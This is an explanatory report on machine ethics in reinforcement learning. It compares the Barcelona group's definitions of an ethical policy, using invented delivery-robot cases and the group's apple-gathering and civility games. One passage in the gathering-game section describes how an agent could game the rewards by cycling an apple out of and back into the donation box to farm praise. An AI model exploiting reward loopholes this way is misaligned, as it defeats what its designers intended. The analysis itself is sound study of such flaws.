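# Defining an ethical policy when normative and evaluative values conflict

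## How a policy gets a normative and an evaluative score

Machine ethics is the study of how to build artificial agents that act in ethically acceptable ways. Much recent work in the field uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. One line of that work, begun by a group of researchers in Barcelona, gives every way of behaving two moral scores. The normative score falls whenever the agent breaks a norm, such as a rule against entering private land, and the evaluative score rises whenever the agent does something praiseworthy, such as helping a stranger.

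A policy that has both the best normative score and the best evaluative score is easy to call ethical. The choice is harder when no policy has both, because the most praiseworthy one breaks a norm. Researchers have proposed several definitions of an ethical policy that either handle this case or assume it doesn't occur, and the definitions differ on which policy counts as ethical. Understanding these differences requires some knowledge of how a policy gets its two scores.

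### States, rewards and totals

Reinforcement learning models the world as a set of states. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, which for a delivery robot might include its location, its cargo and the time. In each state the agent chooses among the available acts. The chosen act moves the agent to a new state, often partly by chance, and yields a number called the reward, which counts as a penalty when it is negative. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) note in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that in the standard model the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen act, not on how the agent got there. The model is called a Markov decision process after this assumption.

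A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state it can be in: if the pavement is clear, roll on; if someone blocks it, wait. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that each one brings. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, give the usual formula, which in plain notation is

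V = average of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first act, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each of two steps and then gains 10 for a delivery, with γ at 0.9. Its total is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. V is the average of such totals over all the outcomes chance could produce. Technical papers call V the policy's "value function", but this report calls it a "score" and keeps "value" for moral values.

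With a single reward, the best policy is the one with the highest score. Learning is a search for that policy, but a given algorithm is not guaranteed to find it. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, which reprints several of the Barcelona papers, Rodríguez Soto (2023) used only methods that store a separate entry for each state and act, because some of them are proven to reach the best policy. He points out that no such proof exists for methods that use deep neural networks.

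Most attempts to make these agents ethical change the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that do so and only 8 that change the policy directly. A designer can combine a moral reward with the agent's ordinary reward from the start, or keep the two separate so that each action yields one number per objective. The second approach gives a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which a policy also has one score per objective. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this format because it makes the trade-offs between moral considerations explicit.

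Once a policy has several scores, "best" no longer has an obvious meaning. If one policy scores 10 on the task and 0 on ethics, and another scores 8 and 1, the scores alone do not determine which is better. They do determine whether a policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Both of these policies are undominated, so choosing between them requires a further rule. One such rule is scalarisation, which combines the scores into one number, usually as a weighted sum.

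### What ethics requires and what it praises

So far this would justify only one ethical score beside the score for the task. The reason for having two comes from moral philosophy, which uses two vocabularies for judging acts. Words such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" are deontic, while "good", "bad" and "better than" are evaluative. Knoks and Slavkovik borrow a list of differences between the two from the philosopher Selim Berker. Goodness comes in degrees, so one kind act can be better than another, but an act is either right or it isn't. An act can also be neither good nor bad, but it must be either right or wrong. Finally, "wrong" means only "not right", while a bad act is worse than one that merely fails to be good. They add that their presentation is deliberately simplified and that specialists disagree about much of it.

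If normative and evaluative terms could be translated into each other, a policy would need only one score. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) sets out the construction in full and describes an older view on which this translation works. On that view, every act is obligatory because it is good, forbidden because it is bad, or permitted because it is neither, so knowing whether an act is good tells you whether it is required. James Urmson in 1958 and Roderick Chisholm in 1963 helped open a debate about a fourth kind of act, called supererogatory, which is good to do but not required. Philosophers still argue over such acts.

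A delivery robot might face all four kinds of action. Handing a parcel to its addressee is obligatory, opening the parcel is forbidden, and choosing the left pavement over the right one is neutral. Carrying a neighbour's shopping up the stairs is good, but nobody could complain if the robot didn't do it. A list of duties and prohibitions would not distinguish carrying the shopping from choosing a pavement, since both are permitted. Telling them apart also requires evaluative terms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow the philosopher David Heyd in treating the deontic side as the minimum conditions of morality and the evaluative side as ideals, which one can commend to people but not strictly demand of them.

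### From a moral value to two rewards

The 2022 construction starts by defining a moral value, such as civility, as a finite set of norms paired with an evaluation function, E. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges some act. E gives acts a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means the act strongly promotes the moral value and −1 means it strongly demotes it.

A consistency rule requires an act's evaluation to be below zero if a norm prohibits the act and zero or more if a norm obliges it, so a designer cannot prohibit and praise the same act. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms do not contradict one another, which excludes genuine moral dilemmas. They justify this by reasoning, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell does, that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides it wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

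The next step turns norms into penalties. For each norm, the agent receives −1 when it does an act that the norm prohibits, or when it fails to do an act that the norm obliges and that was open to it in that state. Otherwise it receives 0. Adding up these penalties over all the norms gives the normative reward:

R_N(state, act) = −(number of norms that the act breaks in that state)

Praise comes from the evaluation function, with everything below zero cut off:

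R_E(state, act) = max(0, E(act))

An act with an evaluation of 0.6 earns 0.6, and an act with −0.6 earns nothing. This cut-off is meant to keep acts that are blameworthy but permitted from restricting the agent further. For example, slamming a garden gate may be blameworthy, but if no norm prohibits it, a robot that does so lowers neither score. The cut-off also saves designers a good deal of work, because they need to evaluate only the acts that deserve praise.

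The last step adds the two rewards into one ethical reward, R_N + R_E, because the ethics literature treats the two dimensions as equally important. The two rewards also remain available separately, and each gives a policy its own score. The normative score, V_N, is the expected total of the penalties and is at best zero. The evaluative score, V_E, is the expected total of the rewards for praiseworthy acts and is never negative. A third score, the individual score V_0, measures how well the policy serves the agent's own task, leaving ethics aside.

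A more positive evaluation gives a larger reward, but the size of a negative evaluation affects neither the normative nor the evaluative reward. A trespass with an evaluation of −0.1 and an assault with an evaluation of −1 therefore receive the same one-point penalty. The group's earlier version, which Rodríguez Soto reprints from 2020, was more flexible. Each norm had its own penalty and a condition for when it applied, and evaluations had no upper or lower limit. Under the 2022 rules, a designer who wants to penalize assault more than trespass has to write several norms that assault breaks at once.

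The penalties also add up, which fits a little awkwardly with Berker's list. If rightness has no degrees, it is not clear what it means for a policy with a normative score of −2 to be worse than one with −1. A natural reading is that it breaks more norms, but a definition of ethical behaviour still has to specify whether the number of broken norms matters or only whether it is zero.

The construction is still in use. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates it, including the split into a normative and an evaluative part. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) have moved from agents with one moral value to agents with several.

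### Why the two scores can still conflict

A conflict is a situation in which no single policy has both the highest normative and the highest evaluative score available. The consistency rule keeps designers from praising what they prohibit, but obligations can still produce conflicts. Suppose a robot has a duty to stay at its post by a swimming pool, and walking a lost child back to his parents has an evaluation of 1. Staying scores 0 on both counts. Walking the child back has an evaluative score of 1 and a normative score of −1, because the robot leaves its post. The designer has still followed the consistency rule, which restricts the evaluation of the obligatory act but not of the acts that compete with it.

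In 2023 the group added a stricter condition, which closes this gap. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require that for every state and every act

R_E × R_N = 0

so that no single act can bring both a reward for praise and a penalty for a broken norm. For a decision that ends after one act, with the state in plain view, this is enough to exclude conflict altogether. If some available act earns praise, take the one that earns most; the condition guarantees that it breaks no norm, so it is best on both counts. If none earns praise, the acts all tie on that side, and the one that breaks the fewest norms is best on both.

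The guarantee fails when a course of action takes more than one act, as most do. The condition applies to each act separately, while a score is a total over the whole course of action. Suppose someone lies injured behind a fence. Climbing the fence breaks a norm and earns no praise, while treating the injury earns praise and breaks no norm, so the product is zero for each act and both meet the condition. But an agent can treat the injury only after climbing the fence. A policy that includes the treatment therefore has a higher evaluative score and a lower normative score than any policy in which the agent stays outside.

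A designer could rule this out too by requiring that no praiseworthy act ever depend on an earlier breach. That would restrict the world more than the designer's judgements, since a moral value cannot determine whether a fence stands between a robot and an injured person. The 2023 paper does not include this requirement. It gives a different reason for keeping penalties and praise separate, which is that an agent should not learn to accumulate praiseworthy acts while disregarding some of its norms. An agent that climbs fences to reach injured people can be seen either as an example of this problem or as an unfortunate exception.

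### The delivery robot

Published experiments do not help much in comparing the definitions that deal with such cases. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely test their agents in the same settings, and that they generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics rather than with a rival account of ethics, which would be more informative. The following case and its numbers are invented so that every definition can be applied to the same facts.

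A delivery robot on a pavement hears someone who has collapsed in a private garden. One norm prohibits the robot from entering private land, and another prohibits it from taking other people's property. An unmarked path beside the garden is private in half of all cases, and the robot cannot tell whether it is. There is a blanket on the porch of the house. The robot can follow one of five policies, but it cannot choose among them at random. Later rewards are not discounted.

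These are the relevant acts, with the evaluations an imaginary designer gave them and the rewards that follow from the 2022 rules.

| Act | Evaluation | R_N | R_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone for help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step onto private land | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Talk to the person from the path and wave the ambulance in | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear the person's airway | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay and watch the person's breathing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
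| Take the blanket from the porch | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Cover the person with the blanket | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row satisfies both the consistency rule and the stricter 2023 condition. The five policies' scores are sums over these rows, together with an individual score that starts at 10 for a prompt delivery and drops as the robot loses time.

| Policy | What the robot does | V_0 | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
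| PASS | Carries on with its delivery | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CALL | Phones for help from the pavement | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GATE | Phones, then helps from the unmarked path | 6 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| GARDEN | Phones, enters the garden and gives first aid | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| BLANKET | Does the same, and also takes a blanket from the porch | 4 | −2 | 3.5 |

Only PASS and CALL reach the highest normative score, 0, and only BLANKET reaches the highest evaluative score, 3.5. No policy reaches both, so this is a conflict. The two norms are compatible, because a robot that stays on the pavement follows both, so this is not one of the dilemmas that the 2022 paper sets aside.

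The norms also do not oblige the robot to help. If a designer added a duty to phone for help, PASS would break a norm. However, the robot could avoid a duty to give first aid by staying outside, because an obligation applies only in states where the agent can perform the act, and a robot on the pavement cannot give first aid.

Further down the table, each additional broken norm gains the robot less praise. Moving from CALL to GARDEN breaks one norm and adds 2 points of praise, while moving from GARDEN to BLANKET breaks another and adds only half a point. GATE lies between CALL and GARDEN on all three scores, earning 0.6 points more praise than CALL but with a 50% chance of trespassing.

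GATE's normative score of −0.5 needs more care than the other figures in the table because it averages two different outcomes. On any given day the robot is equally likely to trespass, which scores −1, or not, which scores 0. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) examines the difference between an average and the individual runs behind it, for agents that earn points in a game and receive a penalty of 10 at each step where they violate an ethical constraint. An evaluator can average the totals and then judge the result, or judge each run and then average the judgements. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it can with other rules. For example, suppose the evaluator squares the penalty so that repeated breaches weigh more heavily. Judging GATE's average then gives a squared penalty of 0.25, while judging each run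 gives 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

The average also doesn't show how breaches are distributed across runs. A policy that broke two norms in one of every four runs and none in the others would have the same normative score as GATE, −0.5, although GATE never breaks more than one norm in a day.

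## Requiring the best possible score on both

The most direct way to define an ethical policy from two scores is to require the best of each. In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, defined a policy as ethical if and only if

V_N = the highest V_N that any policy has, and

V_E = the highest V_E that any policy has.

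This requirement is intended for tasks where the agent must meet its ethical objective completely. For example, a robot sent to buy an object should never decide to steal it.

The agent's own task matters only in choosing among ethical policies. The ethical policies with the highest individual score V_0 are ethical-optimal, and these are the ones a designer wants the agent to learn. If two policies reach the maximum on both moral scores and one delivers a parcel sooner, the faster one is ethical-optimal. An even faster policy that breaks an avoidable norm is excluded because it isn't ethical.

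A finite model always has a policy with the highest normative score and a policy with the highest evaluative score, but these may be different policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy has the highest score on both. This assumption underlies their guarantees, including their proof that a large enough weight on the ethical rewards makes ethical-optimal policies the best ones to learn.

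The paper defends the condition in a footnote by citing the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that an agent can be obliged to do only what it is able to do. By this reasoning, if we want an agent to behave ethically, it must be able to do so. But I think the principle supports a different conclusion.

The principle implies that an agent has no obligation to do what it cannot do. So where no policy is best on both scores, the agent has no obligation to be best on both, and a definition of ethical behaviour should require something else. The existence condition keeps the requirement but excludes situations where no agent could meet it. The principle also concerns obligations, whereas the evaluative score rewards acts that the group itself describes as commendable rather than required. This raises the separate objection that the definition demands too much.

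### The delivery robot has no ethical policy

In the case of the collapsed person, the scores to match are 0 and 3.5.

| Policy | V_N | V_E | Highest V_N? | Highest V_E? | Ethical in the 2021 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| CALL | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| GATE | −0.5 | 1.6 | No | No | No |
| GARDEN | −1 | 3 | No | No | No |
| BLANKET | −2 | 3.5 | No | Yes | No |

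All five policies fail to meet the definition. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call any such policy "unethical", so the robot that phones for help gets the same label as the robot that rolls past. The definition sorts policies into two groups but does not rank the policies within each group. It also leaves the robot without an ethical-optimal policy, because there are no ethical policies whose individual scores could be compared.

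Whether a policy is ethical depends on what else the robot could have done. Suppose a high wall blocks both the garden and the path, leaving only PASS and CALL. The highest scores are then 0 and 1, and CALL has both, so it is ethical. Without the wall, CALL is unethical, although the robot makes the same phone call and breaks no norm in either case.

A small amount of extra praise can leave the robot with no ethical policy. Suppose the owner of the garden lets the robot in, so that entering breaks no norm. GARDEN now scores 0 and 3. But the robot can still take the blanket from the porch without permission, and that policy scores −1 and 3.5, with the extra half point for covering the person. Neither policy has the best score on both, so the robot again has no ethical policy.

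Rare conflicts have the same effect as common ones. Suppose the robot comes across such an emergency on one day in a thousand, and on all other days it can do its job without breaking a norm or missing a chance to earn praise. Before the day begins, a robot that would phone has an expected normative score of 0 and an expected evaluative score of 0.001. A robot that would follow BLANKET has expected scores of −0.002 and 0.0035. No policy has both 0 and 0.0035, so none is ethical, however well the robot behaves on the other 999 days.

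If no policy gets the best possible score on both, a learning algorithm will still produce a policy, and the robot will still do something on the day of the emergency. The 2021 algorithm looks for the highest sum of the two scores, so it finds the policies that are best on both only when such policies exist.

### Violations that no policy can avoid

In words, the 2021 definition describes a policy that obeys all the norms while acting as praiseworthily as possible. The formula is more lenient, since the highest normative score available may be below zero. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues brought the formula into line with the words by requiring

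V_N = 0, and

V_E = the highest V_E that any policy has.

The change makes no difference in the delivery robot example, because the robot can obey every norm by staying on the pavement. It matters when every policy breaks a norm. Suppose the pavement is so icy that the robot slides off it whatever it does. If it steers left, it crosses one private garden, and if it steers right, it crosses two. Either way, it stops beside the injured person and gives the same aid. Both policies have an evaluative score of 3, but LEFT has a normative score of −1 and RIGHT has a normative score of −2.

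Under the 2021 definition, LEFT is ethical because no policy does better on either score, and RIGHT is not. Under the 2022 definition, neither is ethical. The stricter 2022 definition therefore doesn't distinguish between doing as little wrong as possible on the ice and doing twice as much, a distinction most people would want to keep.

If every policy carries some chance of a violation, none can have a normative score of zero, because the score is an average of totals that are never above zero. In the walled garden, CALL was ethical with scores of 0 and 1. If a gust of wind has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the robot over a property line whatever it does, PASS scores −0.001 and 0, and CALL scores −0.001 and 1. CALL is still ethical in the 2021 sense, but no policy is ethical in the 2022 sense, so the existence condition fails, along with the guarantees that rest on it. A rarer gust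 would bring the normative scores closer to zero, but they would still be below it.

One could reply that an unavoidable trespass shouldn't count as a violation, since "ought implies can". The 2022 penalties already make this exception for obligations but not for prohibitions, so an agent that performs a prohibited act loses a point even if every alternative was also prohibited. A designer could add the exception for prohibitions, but it would have to cover whole courses of action, not just single acts, because the robot on the ice may have had a choice at each moment and still had no way to avoid both gardens.

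The 2021 definition gets a similar result without an exception by comparing each policy with the best one available. The result therefore depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the robot promises two customers at opposite ends of town a delivery at the same hour. It must then break at least one promise, so a policy that keeps the other can have the best normative score available. At the start of the day, however, the robot could have declined the second order and broken no promise. A designer who applies the definition only after the double booking will excuse a conflict that the robot caused.

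### The case for a strict definition

One argument in the 2022 paper bears on how much this matters. The paper sets true moral dilemmas aside, citing Russell's point that they have good arguments on every side.

Russell's reasoning about dilemmas covers only some of the cases the definition leaves out. The garden case is not such a dilemma, and the icy pavement involves only one norm. Even in a real dilemma, some options may have no good argument behind them. The double-booked robot can deliver to one customer, to the other, or to neither. There may be equally good arguments for either delivery, but there is no good argument for making neither. All three options fail the 2022 definition because each breaks a promise. The 2021 definition at least excludes delivering to neither customer, which has a normative score of −2 instead of −1. Russell's reasoning may show that a designer needn't worry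 about which delivery the robot makes, but the designer still needs a standard that requires the robot to make one.

The other argument is in a footnote, where Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that their definition may seem too restrictive. They ask readers to treat it as a requirement for proving guarantees and compare it to the assumption in game theory that a rational agent always tries to maximise its utility. Real people don't always do this, but the assumption supports the field's most important results.

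Like game theory, both definitions require the maximum and not something close to it, and that kind of idealisation can be useful. But a player in game theory maximises only one number, and at least one option in a finite list always has the highest utility, so this requirement can always be met. If an option must have the highest value of two numbers at once, there may be no option that qualifies.

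The strict definition is therefore defensible as the premise of a theorem that applies only when some policy is best on both scores. But the theorem does not require calling every other policy "unethical". In the delivery case, all five policies fail the definition, which is better read as a sign that the theorem does not apply than as a moral judgement on the robot that phoned for help.

### When other agents can help

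So far the robot has been the only agent making decisions. In 2023 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended the definition to several agents that learn in the same environment. Each agent's scores depend on the joint policy, the list of policies that all the agents follow. An agent's policy is ethical if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, no other policy would give that agent a higher normative score or a higher evaluative score. As in 2021, the formula uses the highest available normative score rather than zero.

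A best-ethical policy has the highest individual score among the agent's ethical policies, so it is the counterpart of the ethical-optimal policy for a single agent. A joint policy is an ethical equilibrium if every agent's policy is ethical given the other agents' policies, and a best-ethical equilibrium if every agent's policy is best-ethical. The idea comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a joint policy in which no agent can improve its score by changing only its own behaviour.

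Suppose an ambulance robot is already in the garden, has phoned for help, and is giving all the aid on the list, using its own blanket. Suppose also that the designer gives no praise for repeating what another robot has done. The delivery robot's options are now as follows.

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CALL | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GATE | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| GARDEN | 5 | −1 | 0 |
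| BLANKET | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The highest normative and evaluative scores are both 0. PASS and CALL each have these scores, so both actions are ethical, and PASS is best-ethical because it has the higher individual score. Rolling past is unethical when nobody else is there but ethical when someone else is giving all the aid needed, which seems right.

The result depends on how the designer awards praise. If a second phone call still earned a point, CALL would have an evaluative score of 1 and PASS would fail. The designer must therefore make praise depend on whether anyone still needs the act.

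It also matters who the helper is. The ambulance robot started the day in the garden and never steps onto private land, so it can have the best score on both normative and evaluative values. Its policy is ethical too, and the two robots are in an ethical equilibrium. If the helper were a second delivery robot that had trespassed to get there, it would face the original conflict and have no ethical policy. PASS would still be ethical for the first robot, but only by relying on conduct from the helper that the same definition rules out.

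An ethical equilibrium doesn't determine which agent should help, either. If two delivery robots are outside the walled garden, either can phone, and one call is enough. The pair is in a best-ethical equilibrium when one phones and the other passes, whichever robot phones. The one that phones loses 2 points on its own task, and the definition doesn't determine which robot should take that loss.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues focus on situations where some agents can meet the shared ethical objective without the rest. In their version of a well-known philosophical example, several agents are crossing a shallow pond when a child who cannot swim falls in, and one rescuer is enough. They also require equal treatment, meaning the same act must bring the same ethical rewards whoever performs it.

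Their existence condition for several agents is more demanding than the one for a single agent. Each agent must have a policy that is best on both scores whatever the others do, and best for its own task among its ethical policies. Because a policy is a rule for every state, this is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, "Rescue the child if she is still in the water, and otherwise walk on" can be the best policy whether or not anyone else dives in. The delivery robot has no equivalent rule, because "Help if nobody else is helping" leads back to the garden fence case whenever the robot is alone.

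### The ethical gathering game

The 2023 paper tests the approach in a small game about the moral value of beneficence, or acting for the good of others. Two agents move around a four-by-three grid in which three cells grow apples. At each step, a new apple has a 5% chance of appearing in each of these cells that has no apple or agent on it. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. Agent 2 is more efficient than Agent 1, so when both move to the same apple, Agent 2 gets it.

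There is also a donation box, which either agent can put apples into or take apples from. The rewards are as follows.

| Reward | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|
| Individual | +1 for gathering an apple; −1 for donating one; −1 for each step with fewer than ten apples |
| Normative | −1 for taking from the box when it already has ten or more |
| Evaluative | +0.7 for donating when it has more than ten and the box is not full |

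Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first computed the joint policy they wanted the agents to learn. They then looked for the smallest ethical weight that would lead the agents to it. The ethical reward is multiplied by this weight before being added to the individual reward. For boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples, the weights were 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9. With the five-apple box, Agent 1 needed a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 only 1.6, and the researchers used 2.6 for both.

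The agents then trained for 60,000 rounds of 1,500 steps, each learning separately. For comparison, the researchers trained a pair with individual rewards only. The table gives averages over 50 test runs of 400 steps. The Gini ratio measures inequality. For two agents, it is the difference between their holdings divided by their combined holdings, so 0 means equal shares.

| Training | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples in the box | Runs in which both survive | Gini ratio |
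|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The ethical rewards changed who had the apples much more than how many there were. Including the box, each row totals 41 to 44 apples. Agent 2 learned to gather enough for itself and then donate, while Agent 1 took apples from the box until it had enough. In one run with the five-apple box, Agent 2 donated between steps 96 and 209, and Agent 1 took apples between steps 97 and 181. Once Agent 1 had enough, it donated its surplus whenever the box had room. When the box was full, both agents went back to gathering for themselves.

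Both agents survived in every test run, even when the box could hold only one apple. Larger boxes mainly reduced inequality, partly by holding apples that Agent 2 would otherwise have kept.

It is less clear whether the agents' behaviour is ethical under the 2023 definition. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that an agent gets the best evaluative score by donating any surplus until the box is full. But the rules allow an agent with enough apples to score higher by taking an apple from the full box, which breaks the norm, and then putting it back, which earns praise. The agent can repeat this indefinitely.

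The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the box is full, the agent has more than ten apples, and the other agent leaves the box alone. With the game's discount factor of 0.8, an agent that takes and returns an apple over and over has

V_N = −(1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + …) ≈ −2.78

V_E = 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.8³ + 0.8⁵ + …) ≈ 1.56

An agent that leaves the box alone has a normative score of 0, which is the best possible, and an evaluative score of 0. Only an agent that breaks the norm can have an evaluative score above 0. No policy is best on both, so the game has the same kind of conflict as the delivery robot's, and the existence condition fails.

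The trained agents had no reason to exploit this, because they learned from a weighted sum in which each round trip loses more reward than it gains. Their good behaviour therefore depends on the praise for a donation being small enough. The 2023 paper, however, contains a proof that rescaling the ethical rewards does not change which policies are ethical, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that a reward of 2.34 per donation would lead to the same behaviour as 0.7. But the proof assumes that suitable ethical policies exist. With a reward of 2.34, the agent that cycles an apple through the box has an evaluative score of 5.2, which outweighs its normative score of −2.78. Given a large enough ethical weight, it would do better than an agent that obeys the norm. The group introduced separate rewards to prevent agents from hoarding praise at the expense of norms in this way.

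The researchers also tried keeping the two objectives separate and training the agents with an algorithm that puts one objective strictly before the other. When ethics came first, both agents survived, but Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. When the individual objective came first, only Agent 2 survived. The researchers prefer to build the ethical weight into the environment because a designer often cannot control which algorithm other people's agents use or which objective comes first.

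### Approximating the joint policy in a larger game

The 2023 method is impractical in large environments because its algorithms store an entry for every state and action. Even in the small game, the researchers had to group similar states together to reduce their number to 18,432. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored entries with deep neural networks and applies the resulting method to a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, but without a guarantee of finding an exact equilibrium.

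In the 2025 work, an ethical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for the sum of the normative and evaluative rewards, so an agent no longer has to get the best possible score on each separately. This solves the donation box problem, since taking an apple and returning it still lowers the sum. It also means the 2025 results do not show that agents can meet the 2023 definition in a larger world.

The new game has five agents, each of which sees only part of its surroundings. An agent needs 40 apples to survive a season of 500 steps, and the donation box holds 15. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to gather an apple, and inefficient agents succeed in 15%. One group had two efficient agents and another had four. In both, the inefficient agents could not survive without help.

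The designer first trains the agents with an algorithm that prioritises the ethical reward and uses the individual reward only where this does not reduce the ethical one. The designer then searches for the smallest ethical weight that produces behaviour similar to the resulting joint policy. Finally, the designer adds the weighted ethical reward to the individual reward, and any agent can then learn from the combined reward alone.

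The search repeatedly halves a range of weights. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and trains the agents at the midpoint, 5. If their total ethical return comes within 4 points of the reference, the weight is large enough and the search continues in the lower half. Otherwise it continues in the upper half. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gives the procedure as pseudocode. The pseudocode returns the upper end of the final range, which is the smallest weight that has passed the test. After six rounds, the search gave a weight of 2.5 for the group with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for the group with four. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and did little to improve their ethical returns.

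To check the results, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents that learned independently from the combined reward.

| Joint policy | All survive, two efficient agents | All survive, four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Reference | 100% | 99% |
| Learned from the combined reward | 100% | 98% |

Survival rates under the learned policy were almost as high as under the reference policy, but the inefficient agent did worse in the group with four efficient agents. Its average individual return was −18.10, compared with −7.93 under the reference policy. The efficient agents gathered more apples than they did under the reference policy, which left fewer for the agent that most needed them.

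The search could not have detected this, because it compares only the total ethical return of all five agents. In the same group, the inefficient agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 to 0, but the total rose slightly because the efficient agents donated more. A definition that judges each agent's policy would require comparing each agent's return separately. The total also combines norms with praise, so a shortfall of up to 4 points passes the test whether it comes from missed donations or from agents with plenty of apples taking more from the box.

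## The public civility game, where the two scores agree

When a policy is best on both scores, the designer still has to get the agent to learn it, and the agent has its own task to pursue. The Barcelona group illustrates its solution with a small game about civility. Two agents start side by side on a grid, each heading for its own goal, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's way. Rodríguez Soto describes three things the left agent can do with the garbage: throw it away at once, which may hurt the other agent; wait until the other agent has moved off and push it gently aside; or take it to a bin.

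In the original 2020 version, both agents learned, and the group added hand-picked ethical rewards to the agents' ordinary ones. The agents took the garbage to the bin and stopped throwing it at each other. In the later version, only the left agent learns. The right agent has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step and otherwise walks forward. At each step, the left agent can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in one of those directions.

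Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used these rewards in 2022:

| Reward | When the left agent receives it |
|---|---|
| Individual | +20 at its goal; −1 for every other step |
| Normative | −1 for hitting the other agent with the garbage |
| Evaluative | +1 for putting the garbage in the bin |

Pushing the garbage aside earns no praise and breaks no norm. Three policies turn out to matter, and the names are the researchers' own.

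| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The scores look odd for a game with rewards of 20 and 1, but they make sense with a discount factor of 0.7, which the researchers used in training. A reward on the fifth step then counts for 0.7⁴ = 0.24 of its face value, so the Ethical agent puts the garbage in the bin on its fifth step. It reaches its goal on the sixth:

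V_0 = −(1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) + 20 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.59

The Unethical agent arrives on the fourth step, for which the same sum gives 4.67. It throws the garbage on its first step and hits the other agent half of the time. The Regimented agent's scores are averages. In half of its runs it leaves the garbage out of the bin and arrives on the fifth step, which is worth 2.27, and in the other half it behaves like the Ethical agent.

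The Ethical policy has the best normative and evaluative scores, so the existence condition holds. Taking the garbage to the bin both follows the norm and earns the praise, and the agent only gives up some speed. Discounting makes the definition a little stricter than the idea of civility behind it. An agent that put the garbage in the bin on the sixth step would leave the street just as clean, but its evaluative score would be 0.17 instead of 0.24, so it would count as unethical.

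### How much the ethical reward must count

Rodríguez Soto introduces the ethical weight with a simplified version of the game. Suppose arriving quickly is worth 10 points and arriving late is worth 5, while using the bin earns an ethical reward of 1 and throwing the garbage earns −1. If w is the ethical weight, the agent prefers the bin when

5 + w > 10 − w

which means that w must exceed 2.5. Using the bin costs the agent 5 points on its task and raises its ethical reward by 2, so each ethical point has to be worth more than 2.5 task points.

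This calculation leaves out the option of pushing the garbage aside. If that were worth 8 points on the task and had an ethical reward of 0, the bin would win only if 5 + w > 8, so w would have to exceed 3. A designer who had settled on 2.6 would get an agent that pushes the garbage aside. The weight therefore has to be large enough for every rival policy:

w > (rival's V_0 − ethical-optimal V_0) / (ethical-optimal V_N + V_E − rival's V_N + V_E)

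where each V_N + V_E is a single sum. In the full game the ratio is 4.08 / 0.74 ≈ 5.5 for the Unethical policy and 0.84 / 0.12 = 7 for the Regimented one. The harmless policy is the harder one to beat, because it costs the agent less ethical reward for each point it gains on its task.

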